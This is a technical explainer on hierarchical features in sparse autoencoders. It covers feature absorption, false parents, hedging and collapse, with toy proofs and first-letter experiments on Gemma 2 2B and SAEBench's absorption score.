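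This procedure largely determines the implication score in advance, as Grandien and colleagues acknowledge. It can also give a worse SAE a higher score. In the table, with equal activation strengths, the three links (animal to dog, dog to golden retriever, dog to poodle) have an average implication of 0.97. If the dog latent missed one more golden retriever, its implication for that breed would fall to 9/11, or 0.82, and the link would disappear. The golden retriever latent would then be directly under animal, with an implication of 1, and the average would rise to 1.

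In the extreme case, complete absorption, the dog latent never fires on golden retrievers. It then has no link to the golden retriever latent, so the pair never enters the average. Detecting this requires labels or another outside source for the hierarchy. With labels, one can measure the dog latent's recall on golden retrievers, which is the share of golden retriever photographs on which it fires. It is best to report recall for each breed, because an average, like F1, can stay high even when the latent misses one breed entirely.

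### False parents

Implication can also link unrelated latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found several such pairs in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model. They call implication "activation coverage" and argue that it is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

One false parent, latent 3098, fired on 20% of the test tokens. Its decoder direction was close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most, and the tokens it fired on shared no recognisable meaning. Yet most of the interpretable, less frequent latents had a perfect implication score with it, so this measure would count it as their parent.

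A latent can be a false parent without firing so often. Latent 1343 responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Two of its children by implication score, latents 7487 and 12625, also concerned time. A third, latent 15275, fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Its implication score was perfect because latent 1343 happened to be weakly active on those words, and any activation above zero counts. A higher activation threshold would remove this pair, but it could also remove genuine parents that soft absorption has weakened.

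Both examples come from Tree SAEs, in which a latent can fire only if its assigned parent does, so this design may explain some of the perfect scores. But Cao and colleagues also found an unrelated pair with an implication score of about 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no such rule.

Comparing the implication score with chance does not reliably separate true parents from false ones. The usual comparison is lift, the observed score divided by the score expected if the two latents were unrelated. For a parent that fires on 29% of all inputs, the expected score is about 0.29. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) linked latents across the layers of two small language models, and required a lift above 2 as well as a high implication score. Latent 3098 would still pass as a parent, because it fires on 20% of tokens and a perfect implication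 score gives it a lift of 5. The animal latent in the table fires on half the photographs, so its lift cannot exceed 2 and it would be rejected even if it were a perfect parent. Even with both filters, 99.6% of the links that the paper found among the most persistent latents connected overlapping contexts and were not strict inclusions.

A random baseline for a whole family of concepts avoids some of these problems. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) compared the decoder directions of parents and children in real WordNet families with those in families whose siblings were random. In SAEs for the language model Pythia-160m, the predicted relationship was stronger in the real families than in the 500 random draws. This is good evidence of hierarchical structure overall, but it doesn't identify which individual pairs are genuine.

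### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues' own remedy is to compare directions as well as firing. If "time" really is the parent of "Monday", the decoder directions of both latents should help to reconstruct the representation of Monday. They define a reconstruction score as

$$S_{\text{res}}(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\ d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, and $d_c^{*}$ is the true direction of the child concept. All three have length 1, so the dot products are cosines. Taking the minimum means that both latents must point towards the child concept.

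Nobody knows the true direction, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe trained to separate the tokens that activate the child latent from all other tokens. Using the child's encoder as the estimate would take less computation, but they show that training makes the encoder nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder, so true and false parents would both score close to zero.

The reconstruction scores are sensible in the cases above. Both time-related children scored highly with latent 1343, while the political latent scored much lower. Latent 3098 aligned poorly with the probes for all ten supposed children that Cao and colleagues examined. In larger comparisons, they accept a pair only if both decoder directions are among the five in the whole SAE that align best with the probe. Since the child is one of those five, a concept can have at most four accepted ancestors.

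Cao and colleagues require both implication, which ensures that the parent is broad enough, and reconstruction, which ensures that it is relevant. Reconstruction alone is not enough. For latent 7487, which represents "Monday", the probe aligned more closely with latent 4002 than with the time latent. But latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and appears to represent numerical prefixes, which overlap with "Monday" in spelling but are not a more general concept.

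The reconstruction score alone can even favour absorption. With the illustrative lengths from the previous section, the full "dog" vector has a cosine of 0.82 with the animal direction and 0.58 with the refinement that "dog" adds to it. The score is 0.58 if the child latent learns only the refinement, but rises to 0.82 if it absorbs the parent and learns the full vector. The fault shows up in the implication score, because the animal latent no longer fires on dogs.

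Some false parents could pass both tests. In the earlier example, 90% of leashes appear with a dog, so the dog latent has an implication score of about 0.9 with a leash latent. A probe that separates leash photographs from all others may well use the dog direction, because a dog in the picture is good evidence of a leash, and the reconstruction score would then be high too. The probe is trained on the child latent's firings rather than human labels, so a leash latent that wrongly fires on dogs without leashes would make the problem worse.

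### When siblings should fire together

Even perfect latents can violate mutual exclusion. Deng and colleagues defined exclusion for labels of a single object, but an SAE receives an activation vector that may represent several objects.

A photograph of a golden retriever next to a poodle should activate both breed latents. Whether both activate on the same vector depends on the encoder. Grandien and colleagues used one vector per image from CLIP and DINOv2, but 280 vectors per image from Google's Gemma 4, one for each patch. Mutual exclusion between breeds is more plausible for a patch that covers one dog, but the model mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the poodle may also contain some information about the retriever. *Geometric Relational Embeddings* (2024) similarly loosens the exclusion constraint when one image is labelled both "dog" and "cat".

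Text raises the same problem. In the sentence "Golden retrievers shed more than poodles", the model processes "poodles" after the other breed and needs both to interpret the comparison, so it could be right for two breed latents to be active on that token. The case is clearer when one vector represents a whole text. Peng and colleagues give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", and expect its vector to show that the text mentions each player. Both are tennis players, so two sibling latents should fire.

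The subject matter also affects how often siblings coincide. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors for the abstracts of scientific papers and grouped the latents into families. They then compared two averages:

$$R = \frac{\text{average number of inputs on which a child fires with its parent}}{\text{average number of inputs on which two siblings fire together}}$$

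In the photograph example, the dog latent fires with its two children on 10 and 8 photographs, and the children fire together on 1, so $R$ is 9. O'Neill and colleagues found median ratios between 6.9 and 11.8 for astronomy, but only 1.2 to 3.5 for machine learning. The lower ratios may mean that the families were poor, or that a machine learning paper often combines several methods from the same family, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two. The ratio also depends on how O'Neill and colleagues formed the families. They kept the strongest links between latents, so two latents that often fired together were more likely to become parent and child than siblings.

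A crossbreed is harder, because there is only one dog. A goldendoodle is a cross between a golden retriever and a poodle. An SAE could have a separate goldendoodle latent, which would be a sibling of the two breed latents and compatible with exclusion. It could also represent the dog by activating both breed latents at half strength, which might accurately describe the model's own representation. A photograph too blurred for the model to distinguish the two breeds could produce the same pattern. A test that only records whether latents are on or off would count all these half-strength activations as violations of exclusion.

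If "goldendoodle" is instead a child of both breeds, implication requires both breed latents to fire on a goldendoodle, but exclusion forbids it. Deng and colleagues proved that a hierarchy is consistent only if no label excludes one of its own ancestors or has two ancestors that exclude each other. In an inconsistent hierarchy, some label can never apply to anything. A hierarchy in which concepts can have several parents must therefore allow those parents to be active together.

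Such overlaps are common. "Husky" and "puppy" are both children of "dog", and a husky puppy is both. In WordNet, "child", "male" and "female" are all children of "person". One parent can have children from several schemes of division, such as breed, age and sex. Exclusion makes sense only within one scheme, and WordNet doesn't record which children exclude each other. For their ImageNet experiment in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2015) had to assume that any two labels excluded each other unless one included the other. They also replaced the absolute ban on illegal combinations with an adjustable penalty, and this version classified images better than the strict one.

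Siblings that fire together are not necessarily duplicates. Cao and colleagues reason that children with a high rate of joint firing represent the same concept, and take the low rate in their own SAEs, under 3%, as a sign of diversity. A low rate does rule out duplicates, but a high rate could also come from distinct concepts, such as "husky" and "puppy" in a collection of photographs of young sled dogs.

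Exclusion is a fair test when each activation vector describes one thing and the siblings divide their parent by the same criterion. The first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues meets both conditions if one considers only the current token, because a token cannot be both "short" and "snake". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can build exclusion into their synthetic data because they choose which true features are active. They justify it by noting that a single entity cannot be both a dog and a bird.

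A fair test on ordinary photographs and text needs labels for the breeds in each input. The test counts how often the poodle latent fires on inputs that contain a golden retriever and no poodle. In the table, this happens on 1 photograph out of 11. When an input contains both breeds, the SAE should activate both latents.

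## Why training for sparsity silences the parent

Activation implication requires the dog latent to fire on every golden retriever, even when a golden retriever latent is already active. Training discourages this because the loss rises with every active latent, and an SAE can often leave out the dog latent without reconstructing the input less accurately. This leads to feature absorption, where the golden retriever latent takes on the dog direction and the dog latent does not fire.

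### One latent instead of three

Suppose a model represents a golden retriever as the sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$a = d_{\text{animal}} + d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{golden}}$$

Here $d_{\text{dog}}$ is only what "dog" adds to "animal", and $d_{\text{golden}}$ is what "golden retriever" adds to "dog". An SAE with one latent per direction reconstructs $a$ perfectly with three activations of 1. Its L0 and its L1 penalty (the sum of the activations) are both 3 on this input.

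But the golden retriever latent could instead point along the normalised sum of all three directions:

$$\frac{d_{\text{animal}} + d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{golden}}}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The sum has length $\sqrt{3}$, so this latent reproduces $a$ exactly with an activation of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The reconstruction is just as good, while L0 falls from 3 to 1 and the L1 cost from 3 to 1.73. (The division by $\sqrt{3}$ matters because L1 SAEs normally keep decoder directions at length 1. Otherwise training could make the L1 cost as small as desired by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.)

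The L1 penalty also falls when the lengths are unequal. With squared lengths of 4, 2 and 1, it falls from 4.41 to 2.65, because the sum of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than their individual lengths added together.

The SAE still has to reconstruct other dogs and other animals. It can do this with the same three latents, if each latent's decoder direction includes the directions of its ancestors:

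| Photograph | Separate latents | L0 | L1 | With absorption | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an animal other than a dog | animal | 1 | 1 | animal | 1 | 1 |
| a dog of another breed | animal, dog | 2 | 2 | dog | 1 | 1.41 |
| a golden retriever | animal, dog, golden retriever | 3 | 3 | golden retriever | 1 | 1.73 |

The encoder can easily turn off the general latents. If the animal latent's encoder pattern is $d_{\text{animal}} - d_{\text{dog}}$, it gives 1 for a cat and $1 - 1 = 0$ for any dog. The animal latent's decoder direction is still $d_{\text{animal}}$, so someone inspecting only that direction would conclude that the SAE had found a perfect animal latent.

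### The proof for one parent and one child

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity cost falls steadily as absorption increases. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, perpendicular and of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| parent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| child | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

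If the input is $p$ alone, the parent latent's activation is 1 and the child latent's is 0, so the reconstruction is $p$. If the input is $p + c$, the parent latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the child latent's is 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$. The two activations add up to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present, and to 1 when only the parent is. If these cases have probabilities $\pi_{\text{both}}$ and $\pi_{\text{parent}}$, the expected L1 cost is

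$$\pi_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + \pi_{\text{parent}}.$$

The sparsity penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, provided that the child ever occurs. If 20% of inputs contain only the parent and 5% contain both, the penalty drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption.

The proof overstates the drop in the sparsity penalty because it lets the child's decoder direction grow to a length of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If that length were fixed at 1, the child latent's activation would have to grow by the same factor instead. The pair's activations would then sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum still falls throughout as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, though from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, so the conclusion holds.

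Only L1 declines gradually. L0 stays at 2 for any $\delta$ below 1, because both latents are still active, and drops to 1 only when absorption is complete. An L1 penalty therefore also rewards soft absorption, in which the parent latent is weakened but still active, while an L0 penalty does not.

The proof compares solutions within one family but does not show that training finds them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data, most of which had nested features. None of the SAEs merged a parent with its child or recovered all the true features.

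### A toy experiment with four features

Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in a much simpler setting. They created four true features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, each with a strength of exactly 1. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one correct latent for each feature.

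The next experiment differed only in that one of the rare features never occurred without the common one, though it still occurred in 5% of inputs. If the common feature is "dog" and the rare one "golden retriever", a fifth of dogs are golden retrievers. The dog latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing on golden retrievers, and the golden retriever latent's decoder became the sum of both directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected. There was a latent for every feature, and the directions did not overlap, so neither a shortage of latents nor superposition can explain the result.

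A fixed strength of 1 is unrealistic, so they also let the strength of the parent vary. The SAE then responded as follows:

| Strength of "dog" | Strength of "golden retriever" | Dog latent | Golden retriever latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The golden retriever latent appears to always add about 0.78 of the dog direction, and the dog latent adds whatever is missing, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the reconstruction already contains slightly too much "dog", and the dog latent can't subtract the excess because activations are never negative. The dog latent therefore fires at full strength for most dogs but makes only a small correction, if any, for golden retrievers.

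Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another variant, the rare feature occurred with the common one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, as a leash usually appears with a dog. When both were present, the common feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. The rare feature's latent must therefore have been adding about a third of the common feature's direction, so it would also add some "dog" to a leash without a dog. This error was apparently rare enough that the gain in sparsity outweighed it.

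Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption if the SAE limits the number of active latents another way. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input and found clear absorption. The data had 12 features. Ten occurred independently with probability 0.15, the parent had probability 0.4, and the child was present in 60% of the parent's inputs. Each input therefore had 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the limit of two. If the child latent also represents the parent, the average number of latents needed falls to 1.90. This leaves room for features that the SAE would otherwise have to omit, which improves the reconstruction.

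In a TopK SAE, the parent's encoder may not need to learn an exception. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that in TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, an absorbed parent latent usually still had a positive score, but other latents outranked it.

### Exclusive breeds and the share they cover

How much of the dog latent disappears depends on how many dogs belong to a breed with its own latent. Suppose that the breeds exclude each other, and that those with a latent cover a share $q$ of all dog photographs. Leaving the animal latent aside, the average number of active latents per dog photograph is

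$$\underbrace{1 + q}_{\text{separate latents}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{(1 - q) + q = 1}_{\text{with absorption}}.$$

With separate latents, the dog latent fires on every dog photograph and a breed latent also fires on a share $q$ of them. With absorption, only one latent fires on each photograph, the breed latent if the breed has one and the dog latent otherwise. Absorption therefore reduces the average number of active latents per dog photograph by $q$. It reduces the L1 norm by less, about $0.59q$ if the directions are equally long, because the breed latents must fire more strongly.

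The dog latent's recall falls to $1 - q$. In the toy experiment $q$ was 0.2, so the dog latent still fired on 80% of the dogs, and its F1 would have been 0.89. If golden retrievers and poodles had their own latents and made up 18 of 30 dogs, recall would be 0.4 and F1 0.57. Each additional breed latent raises $q$, so a wider SAE can cover more breeds while its dog latent misses more dogs. This fits with the higher absorption rates that Chanin and colleagues measured in wider SAEs for language models.

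Mutually exclusive breed latents can easily absorb "dog" because only one fires at a time, so the SAE adds the dog direction exactly once. But "husky" and "puppy" can both fire on the same dog. If both had absorbed "dog", a husky puppy's reconstruction would contain the dog direction twice, and no other latent could simply subtract the extra copy. When such overlaps are common, at most one of the two sets of latents (breeds or ages) can absorb "dog" completely without causing errors.

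At $q = 1$, the dog latent never fires. Training can then reuse it for an unrelated concept, so absorption frees a latent in the dictionary as well as reducing the number of active latents. The dog direction remains only as a shared part of the breeds' decoder directions. Averaging those directions approximately recovers it, because the shared part stays the same while the differences largely cancel. If the dog direction and the refinements are equally long, the cosine between the average and the true dog direction is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ for $n$ breeds, which is 0.89 for four breeds and 0.995 for a hundred. But this requires knowing which latents represent dog breeds, which is the information a dog latent should have provided.

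It's debatable whether the SAE has made a mistake in this extreme case. If every dog has a known breed and all strengths are fixed, a model that adds a "dog" direction to a "poodle" direction produces the same activations as a model with only one direction per breed, all of them overlapping. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it cannot distinguish the two. Interventions on the model, such as the category edits by Sakata and colleagues, are better suited to finding out which structure it uses.

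### Is absorption a cheaper solution or a trap?

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) explains absorption without relying on a sparsity penalty. It also assumes that a parent is active exactly when one of its children is. In its example, "dog" has four breeds, and one latent represents only Border collies while another represents golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds.

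They prove that arrangements of this kind can be partial minima of the reconstruction error. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, as long as each latent still fires on the same concepts. Training could therefore get stuck there, even though a better solution exists.

If absorption is a suboptimal solution where training gets stuck, better optimisation should reduce it, but if it is the solution with the lowest loss, better optimisation should produce more of it. The toy experiment favours the second explanation, because the same SAE recovered all four features when they were independent and showed absorption once two of them formed a hierarchy. Tang and colleagues' result applies to any grouping of concepts that an encoder can produce, including a latent for huskies and horses, so it doesn't explain why the exceptions should follow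 hierarchies. It also gives little indication of how often training gets stuck.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about width. Their theory predicts that a parent latent may disappear as an SAE grows, but should return in an even larger one. They found some examples in their text-embedding models, where recovery of the parent fell with width and then rose again. The theory assumes that the number of latents allowed to be active is well matched to the number of true features in an input. Absorption then has little benefit, because the SAE can already use a latent for every feature, and it becomes less favorable when the parent's strength varies independently. The coverage argument instead assumes a penalty for each active latent. The two results are therefore compatible, but they suggest that widening an SAE without also choosing the right L0 may not bring the parent back.

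### Splitting, hedging and collapse

Absorption is one of several ways in which an SAE can lose part of a hierarchy. In the following table, $p$ is the dog direction and $c$ is the refinement for golden retrievers:

| Outcome | Dog latent | Golden retriever latent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hierarchy | fires on all dogs, adds $p$ | adds $c$ |
| Absorption | fires on dogs except golden retrievers, adds $p$ | adds $p + c$ |
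| Feature splitting | replaced by narrower latents | adds $p + c$ |
| Feature hedging | fires on all dogs, adds $p$ plus a little of $c$ | none |
| Collapse into the parent | fires on all dogs, adds $p$ | none |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines some of these outcomes with sets. Let $C_{\text{golden}}$ be the set of golden retriever photographs, and let $N_{\text{dog}}$ be the set of photographs on which the dog latent fires. Absorption means that some golden retrievers fall outside $N_{\text{dog}}$:

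$$\mu\big(C_{\text{golden}} \setminus N_{\text{dog}}\big) > 0$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of drawing such a photograph. Taken literally, this includes any golden retriever that the dog latent misses, even one in a blurred photograph. To establish absorption in the usual sense, one must also show that another latent supplies the missing dog direction.

Feature splitting means that a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. In terms of sets,

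$$N_{\text{dog}} \approx N_1 \cup N_2 \cup \dots \cup N_r, \qquad N_j \cap N_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \ne l.$$

Chanin and colleagues found such a split in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with capital "L". They consider this mostly harmless, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter.

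The set definition does not fully separate splitting from absorption, since "dogs except golden retrievers" and "golden retrievers" are also disjoint and together cover all dogs. Absorption is misleading because one of the pieces still looks like a general dog latent, while its exceptions are hard to guess. As $q$ approaches 1, the general-looking piece shrinks to nothing, leaving an ordinary split into breeds.

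Hedging has a different cause. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a parent and child with the same frequencies as in the absorption experiment (25% and 5%), but gave the SAE only one latent. Ideally, that latent would have represented only the parent. Instead, it learned a mixture in which the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's.

Reconstruction error alone explains why the parent's latent tilts towards the child. A fifth of the parent's inputs also contain the child, so a slight tilt reduces the error on those inputs by more than it increases the error on the rest. If we ignore the constant offsets, the single direction with the smallest squared error contains 0.24 parts of the child for each part of the parent, which matches the experiment. A stronger L1 penalty did not reduce the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent, so tilting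 doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Hedging is worst in narrow SAEs, where many features have no latent, while absorption requires latents for both parent and child and gets worse with width. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to both the encoder and the decoder of the parent latent, whereas absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder and leaves its decoder unchanged. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy, since any correlation between features can be enough. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one acquired a negative component of the other.

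### When several children collapse into their parent

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the opposite fault, in which an SAE represents a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, only by their shared "fruit" direction. The parent latent fires and the children are missing, whereas in the usual kind of absorption the children fire and the parent does not. They acknowledge the difference and note that their theory does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured. "Collapse into the parent" is a clearer name for what they describe.

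Zhang and colleagues derive when this collapse reduces the loss. Each child has the vector $p + \alpha r_i$, where $p$ is the parent direction, $r_i$ is the child's own refinement and $\alpha$ is the strength of the refinement. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If $k$ children are active at once, the activation vector is

$$x = k\,p + \alpha \sum_{i \text{ active}} r_i.$$

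The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. The researchers compare an SAE that has one latent per child with an SAE that has only a parent latent. The child latents reconstruct $x$ perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. The parent latent reconstructs $kp$ and loses the $k$ refinements, for a total cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. Collapse is at least as cheap if

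$$\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} \qquad (k \ge 2).$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two active children and $1.5\alpha^2$ for three, and it approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows. Training therefore favors collapse most when many children are active together and differ little from one another.

With mutual exclusion, only one child is active at a time. The child latent then costs $\lambda$, while the parent latent costs $\lambda + \alpha^2$. Both use one active latent, but the parent latent also loses the refinement, so collapse never pays, however large the sparsity penalty. (This assumes that the SAE has enough latents for all the children. A narrow SAE may still have to represent several breeds with one latent.)

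But neither of these two options is a correct hierarchy. The child latents point along $p + \alpha r_i$, so they already contain the parent direction, exactly as in complete absorption. Separate latents for the parent and the refinements would need $k + 1$ active latents:

| Latents in the SAE | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost | Cost for $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parent and refinements | $k + 1$ | 0 | $\lambda(k+1)$ | $2\lambda$ |
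| children that contain the parent | $k$ | 0 | $\lambda k$ | $\lambda$ |
| parent only | 1 | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2$ |

The training loss is always $\lambda$ higher for the correct hierarchy than for children that contain the parent. Mutual exclusion therefore keeps the children from collapsing but doesn't stop them from absorbing the parent.

Zhang and colleagues checked the threshold on synthetic data for 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, with each child active 30% of the time. For each combination, they computed both losses on 20,000 samples and found the value of $\lambda$ at which collapse had the lower loss for at least half of the samples with two or more active children. All 30 values were within 5.3% of the prediction. This is limited support for the threshold, because the check uses the same two loss formulas from which the threshold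 follows. It mainly confirms that one can replace the varying number of active children with its most common value.

As a more demanding test, the researchers trained TopK SAEs for 16 of the combinations. In 12 of them, the change from child latents to a parent latent came within one step of the predicted number of allowed active latents. The four exceptions were all families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual refinements. The researchers show that, on a single input, such a mixture never has a lower loss than the better of the two pure options. But an SAE has to reconstruct many inputs with different numbers of active children, so having both kinds of latent can still be useful. The comparison is also approximate, because a TopK SAE has a fixed limit on active latents instead of a penalty $\lambda$ for each one.

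## What tests on language models show about absorption

Researchers decide which features exist in a toy experiment, but nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. A test for absorption therefore needs a parent concept with indisputable labels. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, because every token made of English letters has exactly one and a short program can look it up for the whole vocabulary.

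### The first-letter task

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt contained solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. The researchers passed the activation vector at the token "dog" to SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. They tested every SAE in the collection that had a width of about 16,000 or 65,000 and was trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

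Linear probes, one for each letter, served as the reference. They were trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest. The model reliably names a token's first letter, even for long tokens that it often fails to spell in full.

For each letter, they then picked the SAE latent whose encoder pattern was closest to the probe. Picking the latent that worked best as a classifier gave nearly identical results. No SAE classified the letters as well as the probes did. At a low L0 the letter latents were precise but missed many words, while at a high L0 they caught most words but also fired on wrong ones. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. No single L0 suited all 26 parent concepts, because the best value also depended on the letter. For rare letters such as Z, it was the lowest L0 tested.

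### How "short" lost its S

The latent for words starting with S, described in the opening section, is number 6510 in a layer 3 SAE. In a prompt containing "snake", "soggy", "steam", "short", "soccer" and "sax", it fired on all of these except "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", fired instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so the two latents add similar amounts of the S direction ($5 \times 0.12 = 0.60$, compared with 0.52).

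To find out whether Gemma uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation: they set one latent to zero and let the rest of the model continue. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so that nothing else changed. They measured the model's preference for the correct letter as

$$m = g_{\text{S}} - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq \text{S}} g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the logit of letter $l$. Removing latent 1085 lowered $m$ by about 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5.

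This result alone is ambiguous. Latent 1085 represents the whole word, and a model that no longer knows which word it is reading can't spell it either. The researchers therefore repeated the ablation after removing the S component from the latent's decoder direction $d$:

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

Here $p$ is the unit-length probe direction. Ablating what remained of the latent had no significant effect on the answer, so the model was getting the letter from the small S component of the "short" latent.

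Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name a different letter by turning off the latent for the true letter and setting another letter's latent to its usual strength. On average, this worked best in layers 7 to 9, but results varied widely, with some words switching completely to the new letter and others not changing at all. Absorption would produce such failures, since turning off the true letter's latent has no effect on a word for which it was already inactive, but the researchers did not trace the cause.

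### The absorption rate

One word shows that absorption can happen in a real model. To measure how often it does, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main latents. Start with the best single latent and add another as long as it raises the F1 of a classifier built on them by more than 0.03. A harmless split, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", then doesn't count as absorption.
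2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on each of these tokens.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

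The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. For example, if the probe correctly assigns 1,000 tokens to S, the main latents fail to activate on 150 of them, and 100 of those pass step 4, the rate is 0.10. The other 50 misses have a different cause or one that the procedure can't identify, so the absorption rate is lower than the latents' overall miss rate.

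The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the exact values matter little. They report that any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, or any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 in step 4, would work about as well. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. The absorbing latents usually had cosine similarities with the probe between 0.05 and 0.15, well above the cosine cutoff.

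Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, mean absorption rates ranged from near zero to roughly a third, and were higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, as the theory predicts. They varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in both L1 and TopK designs, so it isn't limited to Gemma or to Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs.

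Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but the letter latents then fire on more words that start with other letters.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It counts a case only if the main latents do not activate at all, so it leaves out soft absorption, in which they activate weakly. For example, it would have counted no cases in the toy experiment where a golden retriever reduced the dog latent's activation from 1 to 0.22. The rate also requires one dominant latent, so it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction.

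The ablation test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. By about layer 18, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) has copied the first letter from "dog" to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Ablating a latent at "dog" then has almost no effect, so the measured absorption rate would be close to zero even if there were a lot of absorption. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in the later layers, but this method can't detect it.

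### SAEBench's version of the score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. For each active latent $i$, they compute how much of the probe direction it adds to the reconstruction:

$$c_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If the main latents together add less of the probe direction than the original activation vector contains, the token's score is

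$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}.$$

For example, if the S latent contributes 4 on the word "short", the "short" latent 5 and a third latent 1, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. Chanin and colleagues' rate would count nothing here, because the S latent is active. The final score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, with zeros for tokens on which the main latents supply the full amount. (SAEBench plots 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.)

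Manual inspection had prompted the change. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved a weakened main latent, several absorbing latents, or both, so the original rate must have missed many of them.

The new score could be above zero even for an SAE without absorption. Its default settings effectively switch off the optional thresholds for what counts as an absorbing latent, so any other latent with a positive contribution counts. An SAE has dozens of active latents on each token, and some will overlap slightly with the probe by accident. The score is also no longer causal, because it measures what the reconstruction contains rather than what the model uses. It is better suited to comparing SAEs than to estimating how many words are affected.

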